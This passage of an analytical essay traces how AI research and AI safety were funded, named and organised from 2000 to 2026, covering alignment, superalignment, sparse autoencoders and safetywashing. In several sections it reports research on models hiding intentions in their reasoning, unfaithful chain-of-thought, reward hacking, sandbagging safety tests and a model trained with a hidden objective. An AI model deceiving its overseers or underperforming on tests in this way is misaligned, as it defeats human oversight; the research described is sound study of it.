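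The number of papers without "language model" among their keywords nearly doubled, from about 8,400 to about 16,100. Some of the growth in papers with the keyword must be relabelling, or something close to it. Papers on machine translation at the main language conference peaked at 64 in 2019 and have been flat since 2022, but researchers who use a language model to translate may now list only the model as a keyword. The keyword also covers models that combine language with images, and work as different as medical question answering and computer security, so it is a more reliable sign of a shared tool than of a shared subject.

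Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, measured how much the technical vocabulary of two randomly chosen papers differs, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. Across computer science as a whole, the average difference fell almost in a straight line from 2015 to 2025, slightly more slowly after 2021, while it hardly changed in physics and mathematics. The researchers attribute the fall to computer scientists gathering around deep learning and, later, generative AI.

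Bekkerman and colleagues' biomedical results are a reason for caution, because most of the apparent decline in those fields disappeared when they removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licences and authors' contributions. They did not apply this filter to computer science. The share of papers there with the same five standard sections in the same order rose from 25 to 55 per cent over the decade, so some of the convergence may also be in format. But the steady decline since 2015 suggests that the field was converging long before ChatGPT.

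### The dispute over AGI as a goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) want researchers to give up the slogan. They describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

The first is an "Illusion of Consensus", in which people use a term as if they agreed on what it means. They call the second "Supercharging Bad Science". A claim of progress towards a goal is hard to refute if nobody has defined the goal precisely. One of their examples is a paper that treated a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination". "Presuming Value-Neutrality" means treating the question of which abilities count as intelligence as a technical one, when the answer depends on what people value.

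A "Goal Lottery", a phrase modelled on Hooker's, occurs when a goal prevails through luck or incentives despite lacking enough scientific or social merit. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite OpenAI's economic definition of AGI and the race for top scores on standard tests as examples. "Generality Debt" means postponing the decision about what a system is for by saying that it will be general. They list eight things that "generality" can mean. The last trap, "Normalized Exclusion", is shutting other disciplines and communities out of the choice of goals. They recommend several specific goals, a variety of approaches and wider participation.

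The complaint about meaning is the most convincing. If one laboratory means a system that earns money and another means one that learns like a child, the public learns very little from a claim that AGI is near. The argument that the slogan damages research is weaker, because Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not compare research done in pursuit of AGI with similar research done without it. They write that AI researchers also disagree about what privacy and fairness mean, and that scientists chase benchmark scores for reputation and money. Both problems would continue without the term "AGI". Companies would probably also keep building larger models, since customers pay for them.

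The AAAI report included a survey of 475 people, two-thirds of them academics and a fifth from companies. The Decoder reports that 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Sixty per cent expected that at least half of a machine's methods would have to be symbolic for it to think like a person. In a posted summary, van der Weij reports that 77 per cent gave priority to designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23 per cent to pursuing AGI directly.

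So most of the researchers who answered doubted the promise that was attracting most of the money. Their answers are good evidence that competent people considered other approaches promising, which is one condition for calling those approaches neglected. The answers deserve less weight as a forecast, because academics have less access to large computers and more to gain from approaches that do not need them. The phrase "current approaches" is also vague. By 2026 the leading systems learned from trial and error as well as from text and used other software as tools, so believers in scaling and sceptics could each claim that events had proved them right.

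### The case for concentration

The best reason for concentrating on deep learning is that it worked far better than most experts expected. In its first successful decade, it transformed speech recognition, translation and image recognition. The most striking result so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

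Only a few well-funded laboratories could have built a system capable of this. It required specialised chips, enormous datasets and thousands of engineers who knew the same methods. If funders had divided the money equally among ten approaches, perhaps none would have become large enough to show what it could do. On this view, a fall in the number of topics is partly a sign of success, because one general method has replaced many specialised ones. Klinger and colleagues concede that some diversity may only reflect academics' inertia, or their lack of skills and equipment.

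This is a strong argument that concentration worked, but it does not show that the alternatives would have failed, because nobody has given them comparable resources. The closest thing to a test came in the 1980s, when governments spent heavily on expert systems and logic programming with disappointing results. That counts against symbolic AI, but the computers of the time were so weak by today's standards that neural networks would have failed the same test.

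The Riemann proof is also a poor example of neural networks succeeding alone, because it relied on Lean. Lean checks a proof by applying fixed rules to symbolic expressions, so it belongs to the tradition that neural networks displaced. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go player in 2016, combined neural networks with an older technique for searching through possible moves. If funders had abandoned symbolic methods, Alpöge would have had no practical way to check the proof's 17 million lines.

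CIFAR's researchers revived neural networks with about $1 million a year, while most of their colleagues thought they were wasting their time. Large investment came only after 2012. This episode therefore supports spending small sums on several approaches until one clearly works, then spending heavily on that one. It gives no reason to stop funding the others at that point, since they would cost very little by comparison.

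### What the choice meant for safety

Deep learning systems are harder to inspect than the expert systems of the 1980s. When a medical expert system made a wrong diagnosis, a doctor could read the rule responsible. A neural network has millions or billions of weights, none of which means anything to a reader on its own. Networks can also fail badly in situations that differ from their training data. Klinger and colleagues cite this brittleness as a reason to continue research on alternatives to deep learning.

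Some research on these weaknesses grew along with the field. From the mid-2010s, work on security and on "adversarial examples", inputs altered slightly to fool a network, became more prominent on arXiv. Companies were over-represented in the work on adversarial examples, where they studied failures that could discredit their own products, but not in research on law and ethics. In the AAAI survey, 58 per cent of respondents pointed to a lack of resources for research on AI ethics.

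Within deep learning, the shift to language models probably made oversight easier. In the mid-2010s, many of the most impressive systems learned to play games by trial and error. These systems could not describe their actions in words, and a designer had to express the goal as a score. People can instead give a language model instructions in English. AAAI notes that developers now guide models partly with written principles, such as a request to answer as a wise and peaceful person like Gandhi might. It says most AI researchers would have laughed at this idea five years earlier, but it also describes such methods as extremely brittle.

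Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The model uses each written step to produce the next, so a person or another program can read the steps and look for signs of a harmful plan. But the written reasoning is sometimes incomplete. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, one of Anthropic's own models mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek did so 39 per cent of the time. Reading a model's reasoning can therefore catch some problems, but finding none is weak evidence that there are none.

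Other researchers proposed designs that would be safer from the start. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and several colleagues suggested that a machine should be uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Suppose a machine estimates that a plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −20 to its user. Carrying out the plan has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20), or −5, while doing nothing has a value of 0. The machine does best by proposing the plan and letting the user decide, because the user will accept only the good version, which raises the expected value to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0, or 5.

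This works only if the user can tell a good plan from a bad one and the machine remains uncertain. A machine that is sure the plan is worth 10 gains nothing by asking. Developers of language models adopted the idea of learning what people want from their judgements, but they usually train a model to score well on a fixed estimate of those judgements. This removes much of the uncertainty that made the original design attractive.

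Bengio, whose work had helped make deep learning dominant, went further in 2025 when he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own and take no actions. One part would generate theories to explain what it had observed and estimate how likely each was to be true. The other would use all these theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. The system could assist with research. It could also check the actions proposed by an ordinary AI agent, estimating the chance that each would cause serious harm and blocking it if that chance was too high.

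Scientist AI is an alternative to building agents, but it would still use deep learning. The hardest objection to answer is that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Someone only has to ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, take that action and ask again. Customers also want agents, because an agent does the work itself. Nobody knows whether such a cautious system could judge the plans of a much more capable agent quickly and accurately enough to be useful.

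Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea. It began in June 2025 with about $30 million, three times what CIFAR's programme cost over ten years but only 3 per cent of Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI. Scientist AI had less support than competing designs, though it is too recent to call a neglected direction with much confidence. In 2012, Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in less than a week on two graphics cards that sold for about $500 each, but to persuade a large company today, a safer design such as Scientist AI would have to perform well against models that cost many millions of dollars to train.

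## How the terms of AI safety steered its money and people, 2000 to 2026

LawZero's starting budget was three times the size of the donation that funded AI safety's first large grant programme in 2015. For most of the 15 years before that programme, the field had hardly any money and a different name.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. He wanted to speed up the development of AI, but soon began to worry about what a machine cleverer than people might do. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described how to design a benevolent, or "Friendly", mind. The term made the machine's motives the main concern, and the institute wanted those motives to stay the same even if the machine rewrote its own program. Most AI scientists ignored the subject, and in 2011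 the institute still had its offices in four Berkeley apartments.

### "Alignment" and the "concrete problems"

By 2014 the risks of advanced AI were getting more attention. The institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Stuart Russell both wanted a new term and adopted "alignment", though people disagree about who coined it. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces it to "the value alignment problem" in an essay Russell published in November 2014. But a contributor to *When was the term AI alignment coined* asked Russell at an event, and he said he had not coined the term.

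Russell and MIRI meant different things by "alignment" from the start. Russell wanted machines that learn what people want. MIRI also cared about other safeguards, such as limiting what a machine could do, and much of its research was mathematical. According to a recollection in *When was the term AI alignment coined*, MIRI dropped "value" from "value alignment" so that people would not mistake learning human values for the whole problem.

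The first large sums came under a different phrase, "robust and beneficial" AI. After a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit in Boston, which invited research proposals under that phrase, according to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that added its own money. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced about $7 million for 37 teams. The phrase was broad enough to cover work by lawyers and economists as well as computer scientists. "Alignment" became the usual name only after a newsletter and an online forum adopted it in 2018.

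In 2016 a group from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried to make the subject respectable among machine learning researchers. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, complained that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". The group's paper, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, put accidents first, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. It lists five problems, which a cleaning robot can illustrate:

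- Avoiding side effects: the robot should not knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Avoiding reward hacking: a robot rewarded for seeing no mess should not cover the mess up.
- Scalable supervision: it should learn to clean properly even if its owner can check the work only occasionally.
- Safe exploration: it may try new ways of mopping, but not on an electrical socket.
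- Distributional shift: if it learned to clean in an office, it should recognise that a factory is different.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) had no grant programme behind it. It gave researchers problems they could start on with the tools they already had, which is probably why it was influential. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who co-wrote it, co-founded Anthropic in 2021.

MIRI's mathematical work became a smaller part of the field, though not through the usual lack of funding. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, the largest grant MIRI had received until then. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it had concluded that AI development would probably end in human extinction and that too little time remained for its research.

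### Three meanings of one word

"Alignment" has since acquired more meanings. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński distinguish three in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026). "Task reliability" means that a system does what its developers or users want, so a language model that follows instructions better is better aligned. "Social judiciousness" concerns a system's effects in the world, so a video site that keeps people addicted is misaligned even if it works as its owner intended. "Takeover avoidance" means that a very capable future system does not pursue goals of its own against human interests. MIRI and its associates used the noun phrase "AI alignment" in this last sense around 2016, before companies began to apply it to making chatbots helpful.

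Work that serves one meaning of "AI safety" can harm another. Jha and colleagues give the example of research that stops language models from making things up. Anyone worried about misinformation should welcome it, but someone worried about AI takeover may object that it makes the system more competent, and a system with a more accurate picture of its own situation can more easily deceive its overseers or deliberately underperform in a safety test.

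This example is plausible, but Jha and colleagues give no evidence of how often improving a model's factual accuracy makes it better at deceiving, and they list this as a question for future research. Another of their examples is better supported. Training a model so that its written reasoning looks inoffensive makes it more pleasant to use, but OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalising a model for expressing bad intentions in its reasoning could teach it to hide them and still misbehave.

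Jha and colleagues say that nobody has made a positive case for some people's view that the aims mostly go together, though they accept that filtering harmful text out of training data may serve several at once. Either way, the ambiguity matters in practice. The European Union's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" and requires suitable evaluations without distinguishing between the meanings, so an auditor could test for racial bias when the regulator was worried about a model copying itself to other computers, or the reverse.

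The broad meaning also makes relabelling easy. Under one definition, a company that trains its chatbot to follow instructions can correctly call that work alignment.

### Superalignment

OpenAI narrowed the term again in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* gave priority to the problem of how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. At the time, developers relied on people to judge a model's answers, and OpenAI expected this to fail once the answers became too difficult to judge. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then use large amounts of computing power to run many copies of it.

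OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the new team. Leike said that most of the previous alignment team had joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The new team was therefore partly the old one with a more ambitious name, though it also took people from elsewhere in the company and tried to recruit machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment.

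That December OpenAI extended the appeal to outsiders with $10 million in grants, in partnership with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $100,000 to $2 million to laboratories, non-profits and individuals, and $150,000 fellowships to graduate students. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. The directions OpenAI particularly wanted included interpretability and methods for supervising stronger models. A comment on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* points out that OpenAI got more credit for the programme than its contribution justified, since at least half the money came from Schmidt's philanthropy.

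The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dispersed the remaining staff of about 25. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the team, who all said it had never received anything close to the promised share. Its computing power came from the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

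The pledge was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, it had promised 20 units, or 5 a year if spread evenly over four years. If the company used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, those 5 units would fall from 5 per cent of the year's total to about 0.6 per cent in the fourth year. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether to expect an even spread, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of it at the end. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem rather than to the team, and said it expected other teams to contribute.

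So the company could have argued in May 2024 that it still had three years to deliver, though closing the team made that defence much weaker. It did not respond to Kahn's questions. The refused requests are better evidence of its priorities than the missing 20 per cent. Kahn's sources were anonymous, some because they feared losing their jobs or shares, but Leike's public account agrees with theirs.

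The sources disagreed about the cause of the shortage. Most said it became worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever never went back to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the problem had existed from the beginning. In either case, the team depended on one man's standing because the slogan had never become a fixed budget category. "Biodefence" had a fixed category at NIAID, so its funding did not depend on microbiologists' approval.

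Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended a different approach, which was to test the models the company was actually building and spend less effort on theories about how to make future ones safe. This view is reasonable, and it is close to the argument in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016). But it doesn't explain why the company had promised so much to the other approach a year earlier.

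### Where the people and the work went

Leike joined Anthropic the same month to lead similar research, and several colleagues followed. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion within a few months. OpenAI moved the others into its wider research organisation, according to Fortune (2024). In September 2024, OpenAI also set up a seven-person "mission alignment" team which, despite its name, promoted the company's stated mission. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that those seven also moved to other teams, and Çıtak's *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (2026) dates the move to February 2026. Headlines that treated this as a second closure of the superalignment team exaggerated the loss to technical research.

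The team's main experiment, from December 2023, used a weak model to train a stronger one. The weak model stands for people and the strong one for a future system that is smarter than they are. Let *w* be the weak model's score on some task, *c* the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers, and *s* its score when it trains on the weak model's answers, which contain mistakes. The "performance gap recovered" is

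PGR = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*).

Suppose the weak model scores 60 and the strong model could score 90. If the strong model actually scores 75, it has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the result is 15/30, or 0.5. A result of 0 means the strong model only learned to imitate its teacher.

Anthropic later gave this problem to AI agents. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two people spent seven days improving known methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97 per cent. Their best method also did well on mathematics (94 per cent) and moderately well on coding (47 per cent), but it made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it on one of its commercial models. Leike co-wrote the full report, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

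Anthropic had given each copy of the agent a slightly different starting point, such as trying interpretability tools or reweighting the training examples. Without these starting points, the copies all quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still did almost three times as well as the people.

A follow-up in August 2026 used agents to reduce ten known faults, including deception, flattery and privacy violations. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that the agents closed 82 per cent of the gap to a perfect score for deception but only 26 per cent for flattery. The agents' best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The comparison favoured the agents, which had up to 48 hours to test and revise their methods. The researchers had up to eight hours to propose an idea and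 could not improve it after a test.

These agents are the closest yet to the automated researcher that OpenAI described in 2023, so the research direction has outlasted the team and its slogan. But they work best where a program can score the result. Chen and colleagues chose faults with public tests and left out problems such as supervising systems that people cannot judge, which was the original reason for superalignment. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. If funders respond to that difference, easily measured problems will get much more attention.

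### From safety to security

Britain and the United States both put "safety" in the names of their AI institutes, then removed it in 2025. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, out of a taskforce that had started with £100 million, and the United States announced its own that month. In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the change as a break with regulation and censorship, and gave the centre the additional job of assessing foreign AI systems.

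The term "security" gives priority to deliberate misuse, which the "concrete problems" of 2016 had left out in favour of accidents. It also drops most of what Jha and colleagues call social judiciousness. But in Britain the new name changed the work less than the announcement suggested. The institute kept its programme of testing advanced models and added a team on criminal misuse. Five months after the renaming it launched the Alignment Project, a grant programme for keeping advanced AI under control, and it has since become one of the main public funders of alignment. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports that the programme had grown to more than £27 million and funded 60 projects in eight countries in its first round.

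The American change went further, since the centre soon published an evaluation that compared the performance, cost and security of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with those of American models. The change of government explains this better than the change of name, because the new administration had objected to its predecessor's AI policy from the start and would probably have given the institute different work under any name.

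### Sparse autoencoders as a package

OpenAI's grants favoured interpretability, among other directions, and from 2023 much interpretability research relied on a single method, the sparse autoencoder. This research is a good test of whether AI safety has had its own version of Fujimura's standardised package.

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, the activity of its artificial neurons. Researchers had hoped to find one concept per neuron, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In 2022 a group at Anthropic proposed an explanation called superposition, in which a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activity across many neurons. Two neurons, for example, can keep three concepts apart as three directions on a flat surface, if the concepts rarely occur together.

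A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate concepts in four steps:

1. Run a large amount of text through the language model and record the activity *x* at one layer.
2. Train a second, much simpler network to turn each *x* into a longer list *f*, whose entries are called features, and then to rebuild *x* from *f*. The rebuilt version is *x̂*.
3. Penalise the network for using many features at once. In the basic version, training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ |*f*ᵢ|, where a larger λ forces more of the features to be zero.
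4. Look at the passages that activate each feature most strongly, and give it a label if they have something in common.

A researcher can test a feature's label by turning the feature up and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in May 2024, its model began to output claims that it was the bridge.

Two groups had introduced the method for language models in the autumn of 2023, and it spread quickly for much the same reasons as oncogene research had. Researchers knew from the idea of superposition what to look for, and they could use the autoencoder to find it. A student could train one on a small public model with a single graphics card. In 2024 Google DeepMind gave away more than 400 trained autoencoders, so newcomers no longer had to train their own. Researchers could also easily score an autoencoder by how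 accurately it rebuilt the model's activity and how few features it needed. They could publish an improvement on these scores without showing that it helped anyone make a model safer.

In June 2024 OpenAI published an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4, in a paper whose authors included Sutskever and Leike. The features missed much of the information the model used, which was an early sign of trouble. When the researchers replaced the model's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4's performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

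The negative results of 2025 concerned the usefulness of autoencoders. In March, DeepMind's interpretability team reported a comparison of two ways to detect harmful requests. One used classifiers built from autoencoder features, and the other used a linear probe, a much older tool that takes a weighted sum of the model's raw activity and needs less computation. The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training data, where the autoencoder classifiers did noticeably worse. Training autoencoders specifically on chat data closed only about half the gap. Another group found no consistent benefit from adding autoencoders to ordinary methods across 113 classification tasks, including tasks with scarce or mislabelled data, where autoencoders should have had an advantage.

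Other results raised doubts about the features themselves. In one large example, only about 30 per cent of the features matched when researchers trained two autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points. Features also received similar automatic ratings for understandability whether they came from a trained language model or from one with random weights, which has learned nothing.

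The DeepMind team responded by giving basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, and said it suspected the field had invested too much in them. Later that year it argued for choosing a concrete safety problem first and then using the simplest tool that works. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers were following this approach. The team still released a new collection of autoencoders for Google's latest public models in December 2025.

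Anthropic had more reason to continue, because it used the features to look for problems that nobody had thought of. Probes do this badly, since they have to be trained on examples of whatever they should detect. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, using autoencoders among other tools. Those three could also search the training data, while the team that failed could not, so the exercise does not show that the autoencoders were necessary. Anthropic also developed a related method that traces how one feature influences the next as a model produces an answer. In April 2025, a month after DeepMind's report, investors including Anthropic put $50 million into the interpretability company Goodfire.

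Sparse autoencoders fit Fujimura's description well, including the rush of newcomers and the convenient materials. But the correction came within about 18 months, from people who had committed heavily to the method. It helped that the experiments were easy to run, since a package that is easy to copy is also easy to test against a simple alternative. Researchers could have compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes in 2023, and the field would have wasted less effort if more of them had.

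### When safety scores measure something else

A convenient score can also mislead funders about what counts as safety research. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues, many of them at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, asked whether common safety tests measured anything besides general ability. If the tests did not, developers could use them to "safetywash" ordinary gains in capability by presenting those gains as progress on safety.

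They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined them into one capability score per model, weighted to capture as much as possible of the variation between models. Then they measured how closely the ranking by capability matched the ranking on each safety test. For *n* models without ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

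where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models have the same order on both tests except that two neighbours swap places, Σ *d*² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A safety test with a correlation that high says very little about a model that its general ability did not already say.

Scores on popular tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge rose closely with capability, while scores on tests of social bias and of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions, mostly did not. On tests of knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, more capable models were more dangerous. Ren and colleagues concluded that safety researchers should concentrate on properties that do not improve by themselves as models grow.

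That is sensible advice for a charity with a small budget, because companies will pay for capability anyway. The correlated properties still matter, because users benefit if larger models are more truthful. A correlation across many models also cannot show that a particular safety method achieved nothing, and it may not last. Jha and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which were trained to reason, made things up more often on one test than the company's GPT-4.5.

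A better check is to change one model and measure its safety and capability before and after, as Chen and colleagues did in their August 2026 study. They rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's scores on three tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, so an agent could not make a model safer by making it useless. However, they did not reject methods that raised capability. Such gains were unlikely in half an hour of training without help from a stronger model, but a funder would need to test for them too to rule out safetywashing.

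### The size of the field and the case for its slogans

AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time staff in September 2025, according to one count, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. That was up from an estimated 300 and 100 in 2022. These figures are rough. They omit academics and many Chinese researchers who do relevant work without calling it AI safety, and they include some institutes where only part of the staff works on it. The totals depend even more on how AI safety is defined. By a rough guess, about 1,000 people in 2023 were training language models to behave as users and developers want, which is alignment in the sense of task reliability. That would be more people than the 2025 count included in all of technical AI safety research.

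The main grant programmes are easier to list, although their periods and definitions differ.

| Funder | Date | Amount | Term used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk and Open Philanthropy | 2015 | About $7 million | "Robust and beneficial" AI |
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and charities | From 2023 | More than $10 million | AI safety |
| OpenAI and Eric Schmidt | 2023–2024 | $10 million | Superalignment |
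| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | 2025 | About $40 million | Technical AI safety |
| Schmidt Sciences | 2025 | $10 million | Safety science |
| UK AI Security Institute and partners | From 2025 | More than £27 million | Alignment |

Coefficient Giving is the largest charitable funder of AI safety work. AI companies probably spend more on their own safety teams than all of these programmes together, but they do not publish comparable figures. Schmidt Sciences says funding still falls far short of what future risks require, but it is seeking partners and would probably say so regardless.

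Many of the programmes depend on the companies whose products they study. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project and said that this would not influence the choice of projects. Schmidt Sciences offers its researchers access to OpenAI's models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the forum, an industry body, took over the second fund in the table after the independent institute that had managed it announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The remaining money will go to "narrowly-scoped" projects on urgent problems. None of this shows that a company has suppressed a result, but it leaves fewer researchers who could offend a company without risking their funding or access to models.

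Defenders of the field's slogans can point out that there was almost no earlier work for them to displace. In 2000 a young scientist who worried about advanced AI had no grants to apply for and no colleagues nearby working on the problem. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* described the 2015 call as an important step for a nascent field, and it would have been hard to invite 37 teams to join that field without telling them what it was. The "concrete problems" and the superalignment grants then brought in machine learning researchers who had never considered the subject. On this view, a vague word like "alignment" was useful because it let people who disagreed about the danger attend the same conference and apply to the same funder.

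This defence is strongest for the years around 2015, when the field was small and a few million dollars made a large difference. But MIRI and Russell looked for a new name because the subject was already attracting attention, so some of the growth that followed would have happened under the old one. "Friendly AI" had also been a memorable slogan for more than a decade without bringing in much money. The later growth is even harder to credit to any term, because within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, ministers who had never heard of alignment were setting up safety institutes.

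## Signs that AI safety research is narrowing, and what they show in 2026

AI safety organisations employed nearly three times as many people in 2025 as in 2022, but growth can make a field's research either more or less varied. The six earlier episodes suggest seven signs of narrowing, though a field could show all seven and still be working on the right things. Nobody has validated the signs as predictors. The episodes became well known partly because something went wrong, and nobody has checked how often the same signs appeared in fields that turned out well.

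Each sign needs a measure and a possible result that would count against narrowing. Otherwise, anyone worried about the field could treat every change as confirmation.

| Sign | Earlier example | Measure | Result that would count against narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work gathers in few topics | Computer science after deep learning | Effective number of topics, counted each year in the same categories | The number holds steady or rises |
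| Safety labels appear on other work | Water filters in the nanotechnology safety budget | Share of "safety" projects that meet a strict, published definition | The share holds steady or rises as the field grows |
| A founding problem drops out of the definition | Drexler's assemblers | Papers, staff and money for each problem in the field's early documents | Each problem keeps its support, or someone solves it |
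| A cheap shared tool draws most newcomers | Oncogene probes | Share of first-time authors who use the tool | Newcomers spread over several tools |
| Rival teams close | Oak Ridge's molten-salt reactor group | Closures and openings for each approach, and where the staff go | New teams take up the same approach |
| Funding calls name methods instead of problems | The AEC's office for fast breeders | Share of grant money restricted to a named method | Funders pay for several methods of solving one problem |
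| Insiders review insiders | Contractors on the virus programme's committees | Share of reviewers who have money or recent papers in common with applicants | Outsiders with similar records win grants as often as insiders |

### Three topics with most of the papers

Only the first sign has good data. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) examined the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing, and three cover AI ethics. A language model first sorted the papers into safety, ethics, reliability and everything else, keeping doubtful cases as candidates for safety or ethics. A second model reread the 8,374 candidates, dropped those in which safety or ethics was only a side issue, and assigned each remaining paper a main topic.

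Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of all accepted papers. They overtook ethics papers, but there is little sign that they crowded them out, since ethics papers nearly quadrupled over the same period, from 318 to 1,213.

Silva and Oduro divide safety into 19 topics. The three largest are interpretability (761 papers), red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses (422), and alignment training (398). Together they make up 72 per cent of the 2,182 safety papers. The squares of the 19 shares add up to 0.204, of which interpretability contributes 0.122. The effective number of topics is therefore 1/0.204, or about 4.9. The same calculation for ethics gives 7.3 for its 20 topics.

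Which field looks narrower depends on how the topics are grouped. Safety looks narrower on the longer list, but when Silva and Oduro combine the topics into seven broad groups for each field, the order reverses, to 4.1 for safety and 3.7 for ethics. The longer list splits fairness, the largest subject in ethics, into three topics, while it keeps nearly all interpretability research in one.

Narrowing is also a change over time, so a single low number can't show it. Silva and Oduro give yearly shares only for the broad groups. The table below gives approximate numbers of papers, calculated from their percentages.

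| Group | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 56% (19 papers) | 33% (417) |
| Attacks, defences, alignment training and testing (three groups) | 18% (6) | 60% (about 770) |
| Theory | 18% (6) | 0.6% (8) |
| Oversight and governance (two groups) | 9% (3) | 7% (about 90) |

By this measure the field has become more varied. The effective number of groups was between 2.6 and 2.8 in 2020, depending on how the smaller groups divided their few papers. In 2025 it was about 4.2, assuming the three groups in the second row divided their papers in the same proportions as over the whole period. The size of the rise is very uncertain, because the 2020 figure is based on only 34 papers and sorting a handful of them differently would change it a lot. But these data don't support the claim that safety research at the main conferences has narrowed since 2020.

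Theory is the exception. This group covers "agent foundations", the mathematical study of what goals and decisions are, which was MIRI's speciality. Its share of papers fell sharply because its output rose only from six papers to eight while the rest of the field grew more than fortyfold.

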